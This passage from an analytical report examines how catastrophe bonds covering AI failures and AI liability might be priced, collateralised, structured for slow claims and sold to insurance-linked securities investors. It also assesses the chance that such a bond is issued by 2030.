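These spreads include the 2% expected loss but nothing for novelty, illiquidity or doubts about the model. Buying less of the bond doesn't remove the charge for market falls, because the spreads are already calculated for a tiny holding.

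The calculation is heavily simplified. It covers a single year, assumes shares stay flat if there is no payout, and ignores income from work. Most people and pension funds own other assets besides shares, and nobody knows the right value for risk aversion. The calculation also assumes that the fall in share prices lasts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American shares fell by about a third in February and March 2020, and the World Bank's pandemic bonds met their trigger on 31 March. Shares recovered to a record high by August, so a patient investor suffered less than the table would indicate.

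Assuming that the size of the fall is known, by contrast, lowers the risk-adjusted probability. If shares are equally likely to fall 10% or 50% when the bond pays out, the average fall is 30%, but the risk-adjusted probability in the first column is 15.2%, compared with 7.8% for a certain 30% fall. A small chance that an AI disaster would crash the market can therefore account for much of the charge.

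### How shares have reacted to disasters and cyber events

Ordinary catastrophe bonds have little connection with share prices. According to AXA IM Alts' *A more diverse ILS landscape*, they have had virtually no correlation with economic cycles. GlobalCapital's *Cyber bond splurge could remain stuck in the ether* gives the example of 2017, when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria caused losses for ILS funds while American share indices rose. It adds that a cyberattack on a big bank or financial infrastructure could damage securities markets and trigger a cyber bond at the same time.

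The fund manager AXA IM Alts prefers to diversify catastrophe bond funds with bonds that cover natural disasters in new places, rather than with cyber bonds. It calls cyber bonds "false diversification" because, although they may make a fund more varied, the fund's clients may already own shares that would fall in the same attack.

The broker Guy Carpenter argues that investors worry too much. Its paper *Double-Whammy?* (2023) compared share price movements after each of 14 major cyber events with those over the whole period from 2000 to 2023. The events included the NotPetya malware and an Amazon cloud outage. As a check, the paper did the same for four shocks that clearly affected markets: the attacks of September 2001, the failure of Lehman Brothers, Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

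The test detected the four shocks, with a p-value of 0.014. For the cyber events the p-value was 0.446, so the movements afterwards looked like ordinary noise. Average share returns in the 30 days after a cyber event were close to those after five large hurricanes. The VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, stayed below 30 in the week after every cyber event examined but exceeded 30 after several of the larger shocks.

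Guy Carpenter earns money by arranging reinsurance and would like ILS funds to take more cyber risk, but its result is plausible. Share prices depend mainly on future profits, and a company that loses a week of sales usually earns much the same the following year. But none of these events is known to have caused a loss large enough to trigger a bond like Beazley's, and investors need to know how shares would react to an event several times worse. Guy Carpenter suggests that an event might have to disrupt the movement of people, goods or money before it caused a broad sell-off.

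For AI, the size of the market charge probably depends on what fails. If a widely used model goes offline for two days, customers lose some income but keep using AI. Shares might fall only slightly, so a market charge of a point or less seems reasonable. If AI agents were found to have been corrupting customers' records for months, companies might remove the agents and cancel orders for data centres, and investors would then expect lower profits for years. Court rulings that made developers liable for all the harm their models caused could have a similar effect. An AI-liability bond might therefore need a much larger market charge than an AI-service bond with the same expected loss.

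The pricing of terrorism bonds is a reason not to overestimate this charge. AXA IM Alts expects a large terrorist attack to hurt financial markets too, but Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* reports that Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, paid a spread of only 5.5% in 2026 on a bond with an expected loss of 2.52%. That spread is about 2.2 times the expected loss, a lower multiple than the average for property bonds. Either investors thought that most attacks large enough to trigger the bond would leave their other investments intact, or they didn't charge enough for the risk of losing money on both.

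### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil accept that an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably lower AI share prices. They suggest that investors could earn the bond's coupon while betting against technology shares. Investors usually bet against shares by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later. They profit if the price falls in the meantime and lose money if it rises.

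An investor with $100 million of an AI bond who expects technology shares to fall 30% after a payout needs to short $333 million of them to recover the principal. If the fall were only 10%, the short position would have to be $1 billion. The next table shows how the $333 million position would perform with a bond that pays a 12% spread, excluding interest, dividends and borrowing fees.

| What happens during the year | Bond | Short position | Total |
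|---|---|---|---|
| No payout, shares rise 15% | +$12m | −$50m | −$38m |
| No payout, shares fall 10% | +$12m | +$33m | +$45m |
| Payout, shares fall 30% | −$88m | +$100m | +$12m |
| Payout, shares unchanged | −$88m | $0 | −$88m |

The hedge works in the third row, the case it was designed for. In the 98% of years without a payout, the investor mostly holds a bet against technology shares, plus a small bond. If those shares return an average of five percentage points more than Treasury bills, the short position costs about $17 million a year, more than the whole spread.

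The last row shows another weakness. An AI agent could cause $350 million of claims at one insurer without moving the stock market. Even a failure that ruined one developer might help its listed competitors, and a short position in the whole sector would then lose money as well.

Put options would be a better hedge against a crash. They pay if shares fall below a set price, and the most the buyer can lose is the premium. Suppose a one-year option pays for falls beyond 20% and costs 2% of the value of the shares it covers. Options on $333 million of shares would cost $6.7 million, over half of the bond's spread. The options would pay $100 million if shares fell 50%, $33 million if they fell 30%, and nothing if they fell 10%.

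Options don't remove the charge for market falls, because whoever sells the option loses money in the same crash and charges a premium that reflects this. The best-placed buyer of an AI bond may be an investor who already bets against technology shares for other reasons, since the bond's coupon would help pay for that bet. A pension fund that already owns a lot of technology shares could get much the same protection by owning fewer of them.

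### Overlap with cyber bonds in the same fund

A specialist catastrophe bond fund probably owns cyber bonds, even if it owns no shares. Plenum, a Swiss fund manager, treated the first four publicly marketed cyber bonds as a single risk. It said a long cloud outage could make all four fail, so their correlation in such an event was "close to 1". Artemis' *Cyber cat bonds issued so far “highly correlated” with each other* reports that Plenum limited the four bonds to a combined 2% of the value of each of two funds.

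An AI-service bond would probably fall under the same limit. Its losses could overlap heavily with those of a cyber bond even if each bond is unlikely to pay out. Suppose the AI bond has a 2% chance of paying out each year and the cyber bond 1.3%. If the two are independent, the chance that both pay out in the same year is 0.026%. If half of the AI bond's payouts come from cloud failures that also trigger the cyber bond, the chance is 1%, nearly 40 times as high.

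The limit affects the price because AI bonds and cyber bonds both count toward it. A $1 billion fund that follows Plenum's rule can hold $20 million of cyber and AI bonds combined. If it already holds $20 million of cyber bonds that pay about 10% for an expected loss of 2%, it would have to sell some of them to buy an AI bond. It would do so only if the AI bond paid more or covered failures that the cyber bonds didn't.

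Space was already tight on this measure. AM Best counted $1.235 billion of publicly marketed cyber bonds at the end of 2025, almost exactly 2% of the whole catastrophe bond market. The figures suggest that AI bonds couldn't count on a large group of investors with no competing holdings, although not every fund has Plenum's limit and some buyers of cyber bonds aren't catastrophe bond funds.

CyberCube simulated 50,000 years of cyber events and concluded that a fund could spread its risk by holding several of the publicly marketed cyber bonds, according to Artemis. CyberCube supplies models for such bonds, including AXIS's, and would benefit from a bigger market. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about which companies share a supplier. Still, the principle is sound, because a bond on a European insurer's customers and one on American hospitals should fail together less often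 than two bonds on large American insurers.

Artemis defended the cyber bonds on other grounds, arguing that funds are used to owning bonds that can fail together, since a Category 5 hurricane that hit Miami directly would cause heavy losses across the whole catastrophe bond market. Plenum valued cyber bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes don't trigger them. For the same reason, a fund full of Florida hurricane risk might accept a slightly lower spread on an AI bond. But if the fund's clients owned technology shares, they should want a higher spread.

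### A model of "AI risk bonds"

Three academics have proposed "AI risk bonds" and built a mathematical model of how investors would price them. An AI developer would issue the bond and define the trigger itself. Investors' money would be held in escrow and would compensate victims directly if the trigger were met. The academics deliberately don't suggest a list of triggers. They expect investors to demand a higher yield if the developer's definition is vague or weak.

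Most investors can't judge an AI system, so accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of the bond's trigger. A neutral body could assign the auditors in rotation, and their fees could not depend on the bond's sale. They would certify good practice, because the academics don't think anyone can predict AI failures.

In the model, Z stands for an AI system's total impact, which can be good or bad. Investors lose everything if Z falls to a negative threshold τ or below. Their beliefs about Z follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and a width s. The chance of a payout, p, is then given by

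p ÷ (1 − p) = e^((τ − μ) ÷ s).

An investor puts all of her capital into either the bond or a safe asset that returns r for each dollar. The bond returns R if there is no payout. Her satisfaction from wealth w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures her dislike of risk, so losing everything gives her zero. In a competitive market the two investments must be equally attractive:

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

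Solving for the extra yield gives

R − r = −(1 ÷ a) × ln[1 − (e^(ar) − 1) × p ÷ (1 − p)].

The paper derives two propositions from this. The yield falls as μ rises, so a developer that makes good outcomes more likely pays less. The yield also falls as s gets smaller, as long as the threshold is below the mean. The paper interprets a smaller s as the result of disclosure and of AI systems that are easier to explain.

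For example, if p = 2%, r = 1.04 and a = 2, and impacts are measured so that μ = 0 and s = 1, the threshold is −3.89 and the extra yield is 7.7%. Raising μ to 1 cuts the chance of a payout to 0.75% and the extra yield to 2.7%. Reducing s by a fifth instead lowers the extra yield to 2.8%.

The directions are believable, and the academics say the logic doesn't depend on the logistic curve, but the size of the yield does. In a logistic distribution, extreme outcomes become rarer at an exponential rate. If the developer doubles the threshold to −7.78, the chance of a payout falls from 2% to 0.04% and the extra yield falls to 0.15%. Under a power law with a tail index of 1, doubling the threshold only halves the chance, to 1%, and the same investor would want an extra yield of 3.7%. A developer that relied on the logistic version would expect to pay about a twenty-fifth of the extra yield investors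 would charge if the tail were heavy.

Another problem with measuring total impact is that benefits offset harms. Suppose a company's AI saves customers $50 billion and one of its failures costs hospitals $2 billion. The total impact is strongly positive, so a trigger based on Z would not pay the hospitals. In the model, an AI system that became more useful without becoming safer would also get a lower yield. A real bond would have to measure only the harm.

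The second proposition is also too optimistic about disclosure. Suppose investors know that half of developers have a 1% chance of a payout and half have a 3% chance, but can't tell them apart. They would price every bond at 2%. If all the developers opened their records, the safe ones would pay less and the dangerous ones more, but the average would stay at 2%. Disclosure lowers the average only if it makes developers behave more safely or reduces the separate charge for uncertainty. Disclosure would still be useful, because a safe developer would have a good reason to open its records.

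The most important omission for pricing is the investor's other wealth. In the model she puts everything into one bond, so her dislike of risk has an enormous effect:

| Risk aversion a | Extra yield when p = 2% and r = 1.04 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 19.4% |
| 4 | No yield is high enough |

In the last row, no gain can make up for a 2% chance of losing everything. A real fund would avoid that risk by putting only a small share of its money into the bond. If an investor with a = 4 put 1% of her wealth into the bond and the rest into the safe asset, she would want an extra yield of 2.2%, slightly more than the 2.1% that compensates for the average loss.

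The model therefore compensates investors for the risk of having all their money in one bond, which they can easily avoid. It leaves out the risk that the bond may lose money when their shares do, which they can't avoid by buying less of it. The model may still produce a realistic yield for some values of a, but that yield would be based on the wrong risk.

### A price for a bond with a 2% expected loss

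No AI bond has a market price, so the best estimate comes from what similar bonds would pay at an expected loss of 2%.

| Benchmark | How the figure is scaled | Spread at 2% expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pool Re's terrorism bond, 2026 | Multiple of 2.2 | 4.4% |
| Average property bond, 2025 | Multiple of 2.97 | 5.9% |
| Beazley's 2026-1 classes | Line fitted to three prices | 10.5% |
| Chubb's aggregate cyber bond, December 2025 | Multiple of 5.4 | 10.8% |
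| Beazley's first cyber bond, December 2023 | Same 11.7 points above expected loss | 13.7% |

The first two figures are too low for a first AI bond, because Pool Re was issuing its fourth terrorism bond and property investors have decades of experience with storm models. Those two figures are better guides to what an AI bond might pay after several successful issues.

A bond that covers AI-service outages, from an insurer that investors already know, could plausibly pay 10% to 14%. It would pay about 10% if investors treated it as another cyber bond, and about 14% if they charged about as much for novelty and uncertainty as they did in 2023. A cyber bond that only adds AI failure to its list of covered events should pay close to 10%, because most of its risk would be familiar.

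Reti and Weil reached the same range by choosing a multiple for a new risk. The agreement gives some support to their price, but not to their 2% expected loss, which both calculations assume. They also intended their bond for much broader disasters than an outage, and they expect AI shares to fall when it pays out. Based on the first column of the earlier table, a 30% fall in shares would add about six points. An AI-liability bond, or one that covered any catastrophic AI failure, might then have to pay 16% to 20%. The upper figure could include part of the charge for a market fall twice, since cyber investors probably charge something for it already.

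Market conditions could move these figures in either direction. *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* (Evans, 2026) cites Plenum data showing that spreads across the catastrophe bond market fell during November 2026, then rose slightly in the last week. The price of Beazley's fifth bond will be more informative because it will be the first since AI-assisted attacks rose sharply that autumn. If investors demand more than 10.5% for an expected loss of about 2%, an AI bond would have to pay more too.

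At 16% to 20%, a sponsor would pay $48 million to $60 million a year for $300 million of protection, while the average annual loss would be $6 million. In the earlier comparison, even a reinsurer that had to set aside the full $300 million charged $42 million. The reinsurer might charge more because its shareholders would also lose money in a market crash, but the bond would still need a sponsor with few other choices.

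## Collateral, contract length and finding buyers

Investors who accept the price of an AI-risk bond still need to know how long the vehicle may keep their money. The insurer might settle claims from a model outage within months, but lawsuits over injuries caused by an AI system could last longer than the bond, and many catastrophe bond funds can't wait that long.

### What full collateral buys and what it costs

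A catastrophe bond's vehicle holds a dollar in safe assets for every dollar of cover. Collateral keeps money available for claims even if the seller of the protection gets into financial difficulty, as Simmons & Simmons' *Asset-intensive reinsurance* (2025) explains for reinsurance contracts. Collateral could be especially valuable for AI risk, because a failure large enough to trigger the bond might also cause heavy losses for reinsurers whose other customers use the same AI model.

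Full collateral is expensive because it can't be shared between risks. Suppose a reinsurer sells ten contracts of $100 million, each with an independent 2% chance a year of a full loss. If it holds $200 million, it would run short only when three or more contracts had losses in the same year, which would happen about once in 1,150 years. Ten fully collateralised bonds covering the same risks would need $1 billion. At the 12% return on capital assumed in the earlier cost comparison, the extra $800 million costs $96 million a year, nearly five times the average annual loss of $20 million.

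If all ten contracts depended on one foundation model and all had to pay out together, the reinsurer would also need $1 billion, and the bonds would no longer cost more.

Collateral protects the sponsor only if it keeps its value. Before 2008, many vehicles bought riskier assets than Treasury bills, including mortgage-related securities, and used a total return swap with a bank to cover any fall in the assets' value. The bank received whatever the assets earned and paid the vehicle a benchmark interest rate in return.

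When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, it was the swap bank for four bonds, each sponsored by an insurer: Ajax Re (Aspen), Carillon (Munich Re), Newton Re (Catlin) and Willow Re (Allstate). No hurricane or earthquake had triggered any of them, but the vehicles held assets worth less than the principal, and nobody had to make up the difference. Willow Re missed part of an interest payment in early 2009, and Ajax Re failed to repay its investors in full when it matured that spring.

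Sponsors and investors responded by changing the contracts. Most vehicles now put the money in funds that hold US Treasury securities, or in notes that the World Bank or the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development issues for the purpose. Investors earn less on these assets but no longer depend on one commercial bank. The sponsor of an AI bond would have a further reason to avoid corporate debt, because an AI disaster that triggered the bond could also reduce the value of any collateral lent to companies that build data centres.

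Someone also has to check that the collateral exists. In 2023 insurers discovered that the startup Vesttoo had arranged billions of dollars of reinsurance backed by forged letters of credit (a letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay). A catastrophe bond is less exposed to this kind of fraud because investors pay cash into an account that a trustee controls.

### When the claim outlasts the bond

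Catastrophe bonds typically last about three years. Beazley's 2026-1 notes provide cover until the end of 2028, and Artemis reports that Beazley staggers its bonds to expire in different Januaries, so it never has to replace all of its cover in one bad market. Three years is long enough for losses that an insurer can count quickly, but a liability claim may take a decade.

A hypothetical bond has a three-year term and $100 million of principal. It covers an insurer's AI-liability losses between $200 million and $300 million, for harm that occurs during the term. In year two, an AI tool that several hospital groups use starts recommending the wrong drug doses.

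| Year | What happens | Insurer's estimate of its total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Patients receive the wrong doses, but nobody connects the cases | $0 |
| 3 | The first patients sue, and the bond is due to mature | $120m |
| 5 | Documents from the lawsuits show the same error at more hospitals | $240m |
| 8 | Courts issue final judgments | $280m |

A bond that paid out based on the insurer's final loss would pay $80 million. But at the end of year three the estimated loss is still far below the attachment point, so a bond with no provision for slow claims would pay the insurer nothing and return all the principal to investors.

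The contract could deal with this in several ways. The next table shows the result of each at the end of the year given.

| Contract term | Insurer receives | Investors get back |
|---|---|---|
| No extension | $0 | $100m in year 3 |
| Three-year extension, then payment on the latest estimate | $40m in year 6 | $60m in year 6 |
| Extension until final judgment | $80m in year 8 | $20m in year 8 |
| Partial release of collateral in year 3 | $40m in year 8 | $60m in year 3 |
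| Commutation in year 3 | $16m in year 3 | $84m in year 3 |
| Cover for first-party losses only | $0 | $100m in year 3 |

An extension lets the vehicle keep the principal after the scheduled maturity while claims develop. Catastrophe bonds commonly allow one, but an extension of two or three years would not be enough here. Extending until final judgment gives the insurer the cover it wanted but is the worst arrangement for investors, even if they lose no principal. Bonds usually pay a much lower spread during an extension because no new event can trigger them. If an AI-risk bond paid a spread of 12% for three years and 2% for the next five, an investor who got all her principal back would earn the equivalent of about 6.3% a year above the return on the collateral, roughly half of what she expected.

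Luca Albertini, chief executive of the fund manager Leadenhall Capital Partners, has warned about this gap between the return managers present to investors and the return investors finally earn. In Artemis' *Leadenhall cautious on ILS expansion into longer tailed & casualty risks*, he also says that slow claims make it much more complicated to decide when to release cash collateral. He worries that managers will promise too much when rates are falling, and that investors who know little about liability insurance will blame the whole ILS market. Leadenhall would rather expand in property catastrophe and other risks with quick claims, so he has a business reason to favour them, but the arithmetic supports him.

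Partial release limits the amount of trapped collateral, the money that investors can't withdraw because the vehicle might still need it to pay a claim. The vehicle multiplies the insurer's current estimate of the loss by a safety factor and keeps what it would owe on a loss of that size. With a factor of 2, the $120 million estimate in year three becomes $240 million, so the vehicle keeps $40 million and releases $60 million. The final loss turns out to be more than twice the estimate, leaving the insurer $40 million short. A factor of 2.5 would have protected the insurer fully, but the vehicle would have had to keep all the principal.

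Choosing the factor is hard for AI claims, such as those over doses recommended by an AI tool, because nobody has a record of how they grow. For car accidents, insurers can compare first estimates with final costs across decades of claims.

Commutation ends the contract early at an agreed value. If both sides think there is a 20% chance of an $80 million payout and an 80% chance of none, the fair value is $16 million, before any discount for early payment. The insurer takes that sum and bears the claims itself. Agreeing on the probability is difficult because the insurer, which has read the claim files, wants a higher figure and investors want a lower one. An independent actuary could decide, or the bond's original terms could include a formula. A formula would help with a widely held bond, because dozens of investors are unlikely to agree on a negotiated price.

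Investors in casualty ILS, which covers liability and similar risks, can sometimes pay another company to take over old claims in a deal called a loss portfolio transfer. *Leadenhall Capital Partners gets ILS fund loss portfolio transfer from RiverStone* (Evans, 2026) reports that Leadenhall secured one for an ILS fund in November 2026 from RiverStone, a specialist in old insurance liabilities. A company taking over AI claims would charge more if it couldn't tell how they would grow, so a transfer may be expensive just when investors most want one.

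The simplest solution is to cover only first-party losses, meaning policyholders' own losses, such as income lost during an outage. Insurers can usually settle these without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. The bond would then return its principal on time, but it wouldn't cover the injured patients' claims.

This is a strong reason to expect an AI-service bond before an AI-liability bond. Liability risk seems better suited to a private fund whose investors agree in advance to wait eight or ten years. EY, the consultancy, says pension funds that invest in sidecars want steady returns over several years to match pensions they will pay far in the future. A pension fund can tolerate a slow lawsuit more easily than a fund whose clients may ask for their money next month.

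### What buyers ask for

Most catastrophe bonds go to specialist funds that manage money for pension funds and other institutions. A fund's mandate, the agreement on what it may buy, often matters as much as its manager's opinion of a bond. A manager might think an AI bond pays well for its risk but be unable to buy it because the mandate allows only assets the fund can resell.

The best evidence on this comes from Johansmeyer's *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance risk*. Between March and October 2023, Johansmeyer interviewed current or recent staff of 12 ILS managers, which together managed $48.6 billion. Eight of the 12 discussed liquidity, and four of those ran funds that generally required it. One manager said that most potential clients lose interest when they hear that a market is illiquid, because "they need to be able to tick that 'liquid' box".

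The managers distinguished between being allowed to sell a bond and being able to find a buyer. Rule 144A lets large institutions resell such bonds to one another but doesn't guarantee a buyer, and Pain likewise found little trading after the initial sale. Yet the 144A format alone was often enough to satisfy a fund's mandate. One manager told Johansmeyer that liquidity mattered to him only because it let him put a bond into a fund restricted to liquid assets.

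The sales that followed fit this account. In late 2023 four sponsors raised $415 million through cyber bonds under Rule 144A, compared with $81.5 million from Beazley's three private cyber bonds earlier that year. But Beazley had planned its private deals partly as practice for a public one, so the difference doesn't show how much extra money the format attracted. The sample was also small, and Johansmeyer has worked for a reinsurance broker that could benefit from a larger market. The four people who didn't mention liquidity all had prior experience with cyber ILS, which suggests that some buyers can do without liquidity.

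Short contracts are particularly hard to resell. One manager gave the example of a 12-month bond with a 15% coupon and four months left. An investor who bought $10 million of it would earn $500,000, which would barely pay for the analysis. An investor who bought $2 million of a small AI bond with a 12% spread and four months left would earn $80,000 above the return on the collateral, less than the $100,000 budgeted in the earlier pricing example for studying a new risk.

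A one-year term would protect investors in an AI bond from models that don't yet exist, while a three-year term would give them more time to sell and spread the legal and modelling costs over more years. One year seems better for a first deal, since investors who wanted to sell after a worrying model release would probably not find a buyer anyway.

A private placement could save the sponsor of a small bond legal and broking costs, but many funds that are required to hold liquid assets would be unable to buy it.

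Investors also want a modelling firm's report on the chance of loss, and preferably a second opinion. Moody's RMS modelled Beazley's 2026-1 bond and CyberCube provided a second view, according to Artemis. A second opinion is useful only if it could differ from the first. If two firms modelled an AI outage from the same public status pages and the same guess about how many customers have a backup, investors would learn little from their agreement.

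Bad experience with poorly understood risks has made some managers more careful. Albertini believes the ILS market suffered over five years from backing risks that nobody had modelled, Insurance Insider ILS reports. According to the article's title, capital goes away if investors don't fully understand the risks.

Investors also want to know that more deals will follow. In Artemis' *Investors show huge interest in data centre risk*, a manager at the ILS firm Twelve Securis asks whether analysing data-centre risk is worth the effort without a regular supply of deals. He thinks his clients could find the risk very interesting, but he wants to see an established market first. If every manager waits for an established AI market, the first sponsor will have trouble starting one. An insurer that promised to return each January, as Beazley does with its cyber bonds, would give managers a better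 reason to analyse the risk.

### A fund that suits the risk

Cyber, AI and data centres are all creating large new concentrations of risk. In September 2026 Albertini argued that investing ILS money in them requires the right fund structures (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*).

When clients withdraw from a catastrophe bond fund that can't sell its AI-liability bond, the remaining clients take on more of that bond's risk. Suppose a $1 billion fund has $20 million, or 2% of its assets, in such a bond. A lawsuit traps the principal, and clients withdraw half of the fund's money. The manager can sell hurricane bonds to pay them but can't sell the AI bond, so the remaining clients now have 4% of their money in it. If the bond later loses everything, they bear the whole loss, including the share that would have fallen on clients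 who left.

The manager could move the trapped bond into a side pocket, a separate account in which every client keeps a share until the claim ends. ILS funds did this after the hurricanes of 2017. It is fair to the remaining clients but annoys those who want to leave and may have chosen the fund because they could withdraw at any time.

A dedicated fund avoids much of this conflict, since its clients have chosen the risk and can agree to lock up their money for as long as the claims may take. It would also avoid limits like the one Plenum set on cyber bonds. But its risk is so concentrated that a single AI provider's failure could destroy the fund, so clients should put only a small part of their wealth into it.

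Managers have begun to build funds for related risks. In August 2026 Beazley partnered with the specialist manager Integral ILS on a platform for cyber funds in Bermuda (Evans, *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform*, 2026). Euler ILS Partners planned a fund of about $1 billion for insurance risk at data centres and advertised double-digit returns (Insurance Journal, *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk*, 2026). At a Bermuda roundtable in June, participants described growing demand for a "fund of one", which a manager runs for a single investor (Artemis, 2026). The investor could choose its own lock-up period and limit on AI risk.

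These funds could help or hinder an AI bond. They raise money from investors who accept unusual risks, but a fund that can take risk directly from an insurer through a private contract doesn't need the insurer to issue a bond.

### When the sponsor knows more than the buyers

Unlike investors, AI developers know which safety tests their models failed, which incidents they kept quiet and what they plan to release next year. This can cause adverse selection before the sale and moral hazard after it.

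Adverse selection means the riskiest sponsors are the most eager to buy cover. Suppose three developers have a 1%, 2% and 6% chance a year of a disaster that would use up a bond's principal, and each will pay up to six times its own expected loss. Investors want five times the expected loss but can't tell the developers apart, so they charge all three five times the average of 3%, or 15% of principal a year.

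| Developer's chance of disaster | Most it will pay | Buys at 15%? | Price if investors knew its risk | Buys at that price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | No | 5% | Yes |
| 2% | 12% | No | 10% | Yes |
| 6% | 36% | Yes | 30% | Yes |

Only the most dangerous developer buys. Investors who charged 15% for a 3% risk have taken on a 6% risk, and once they realise this they raise the price to 30%. With full information, all three developers would have bought. Credible disclosure could therefore enlarge the market even if it didn't lower the average price. A law requiring every developer to buy would also keep the safe ones in the market, but at a single price they would subsidise the dangerous one.

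Developers could also show that they are safe by offering to keep part of the loss, because a dangerous developer would be less willing to make that offer. If a developer kept 30% of a $300 million loss, its average annual cost would be $0.9 million with a 1% annual chance of disaster and $5.4 million with a 6% chance.

Moral hazard means that a protected sponsor takes less care. Suppose a $5 million round of safety testing would cut a developer's yearly chance of a $300 million disaster from 3% to 1%. Testing would save an average of $6 million a year, so an uninsured developer would pay for it. If a bond covered the whole loss at a fixed coupon, the developer would save nothing by testing. If the developer kept 25% of the loss, it would save $1.5 million, still less than the tests cost. It would have to keep more than five sixths of the loss to gain from testing, which would leave less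 than a sixth covered. Keeping part of the loss also encourages testing only if the developer could afford to pay that part.

A coupon linked to an audit gives the developer a much stronger reason to test in this example, because investors can see the precaution and reward it. If auditors confirmed the testing and investors kept the same multiple of 5, the two-point fall in expected loss would cut the spread by 10 points and save the developer $30 million a year. Even a four-point cut, the range of Reti and Weil's index-linked coupon, would save more than the tests cost.

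The developer has much less reason to take precautions that auditors can't see. Auditors can confirm that it ran a test, but may not notice that it ignored a worrying result or chose questions the model was likely to answer well. Audit results also go out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a three-year bond, so a single audit before the sale would be a poor guide to the final year. The contract would have to require new audits after major releases, and the developer would have to accept that its coupon might rise at an inconvenient time.

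Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, much as American rules require for cyber incidents, and set up a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on aviation's. They also want insurers to consider requiring a structured forensic report before paying a major claim. These measures would help investors learn from past failures. They would do less to reveal a flaw in a model that the developer hasn't yet released, and nothing to reveal a flaw the developer doesn't know about. In that last case, investors face ordinary uncertainty even if the developer is honest.

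Having an insurer sponsor the bond reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The insurer can't decide to skip a developer's safety test, and it may know little more than investors about what the developer is doing. But after selling the bond, it could start insuring riskier customers. Annual limits on changes to the portfolio would help, as would having the insurer keep a share of each layer. Insurers and reinsurers may also be more open with bond investors than with one another. Pain notes that reinsurers dislike giving their underwriting and claims data to other reinsurers, who are usually their competitors.

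### More buyers than bonds

The recent history of cyber bonds suggests that an AI-risk bond could find buyers despite all these demands. In September 2026 Brittany Baker of CyberCube told Artemis that there was "more investor demand than sponsor supply" for cyber bonds (*ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026). No insurer had sold one under Rule 144A that year. Baker blamed cheap reinsurance, and added that cyber was still too small a part of most insurers' risk to get much of their attention. Many investors had meanwhile studied the risk and were probably adding it to their mandates.

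CyberCube sells models to this market and would like it to grow, but Beazley's enlarged deal of December 2025 supports Baker's view. It was the biggest cyber bond up to that time, according to Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*. Beazley's pending fifth bond will test demand again.

Excess demand also depends on price. Investors may want more cyber bonds at a spread of 9% than at 5%, while insurers that can buy cheap reinsurance may want to issue only at 5%. Baker expects bonds to become more competitive as their spreads fall and reinsurance becomes more expensive.

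An established cyber sponsor could probably draw on this demand to sell a bond that adds AI failure to its covered events. A bond that covered only AI outages would need more explaining to investors, and some funds might have to change their mandates to buy it.

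## Judging whether a bond will be issued before 2030

An established cyber sponsor could add AI failure to its next bond, and a reinsurer could write a small bond on model outages using terms investors already know. Neither needs a technical breakthrough, but it is unclear whether anyone will have enough reason to do it by 31 December 2029. A reasonable estimate is about a one-in-three chance that an AI-risk bond of any size reaches outside investors by then, and about a one-in-six chance that a publicly marketed bond of at least $50 million does.

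### What would count

People who disagree about the forecast should be able to settle it in 2030, so the terms need to be exact. The forecast comes true if someone sells a bond that meets all of these conditions:

- Investors can lose principal, and at least one of them is independent of the sponsor.
- The terms name the failure of an AI system, or liability for harm that an AI system caused, as an event the bond covers.
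- The sale closes after 5 December 2026 and no later than 31 December 2029.
- By 31 March 2030 a deal directory, a stock exchange notice or a party to the deal publicly confirms the AI terms.

A private reinsurance contract doesn't count, and neither does a cyber bond that covers "any system failure" without mentioning AI, even if an AI failure would trigger the bond. A cloud-outage bond that lists a model-hosting service among its covered services counts if it can pay when only that service fails.

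The last condition makes the forecast slightly harder to meet, because offering documents are confidential.

This section gives one probability for private placements of any size and another for Rule 144A bonds of at least $50 million. A smaller 144A deal would count with the private placements. The $50 million threshold would exclude every Cumulus Re bond so far.

### How earlier perils reached the market

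Cyber attacks, terrorism and banks' operational losses were all once new to bond investors.

| Peril | Insurance began | First dedicated bond | Sponsors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Late 1990s | January 2023, $45m | Five |
| Terrorism in Britain | 1993, when Pool Re began | February 2019, £75m | Pool Re only |
| A bank's operational losses | Decades earlier, for fraud by staff | 2016, CHF 220m | Credit Suisse only |

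Beazley's first cyber bond was a small, one-year private placement that paid if a single event cost the insurer more than $300 million, according to Locke Lord (2023). Private deals gave investors more control over the terms, according to Insurance Journal. AXIS sold the first 144A cyber bond in November 2023, and its finance chief expected the $75 million deal to become a template for the market.

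It did at first, and by the end of 2023 four insurers had sold 144A cyber bonds. But in 2025 only Beazley, Chubb and Hannover Re issued cyber bonds, all repeat sponsors, and the rating agency S&P thought AXIS and Swiss Re were unlikely to renew theirs (Artemis' *Cyber ILS still an effective alternative capital solution for large-scale, systemic risk*). At the end of that year, Beazley's four deals made up $810 million of the $1.235 billion of 144A cyber bonds outstanding. Nobody offered another until Beazley returned in November 2026.

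S&P blamed competition from reinsurers, which already received about 44% of cyber insurers' premiums in 2024, for holding back the market for cyber insurance-linked securities (ILS). In July 2026 it still thought ample reinsurance was limiting the market, according to Willard (2026), *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*.

Pool Re has been the only regular sponsor of terrorism bonds. A 2003 deal, Golden Goal Finance, covered the cancellation of an event for several reasons, including terrorism (Artemis, *First terrorism risk cat bond oversubscribed*), but Pool Re sold the first bond that covered only terrorism in 2019. It had its own model of attacks, which Cranfield University had calibrated with simulations of air and gas flow (Counter Terror Business, *Pool Re issues £75 million terrorism reinsurance bond*). Britain had also just introduced rules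 that let insurers issue such bonds there.

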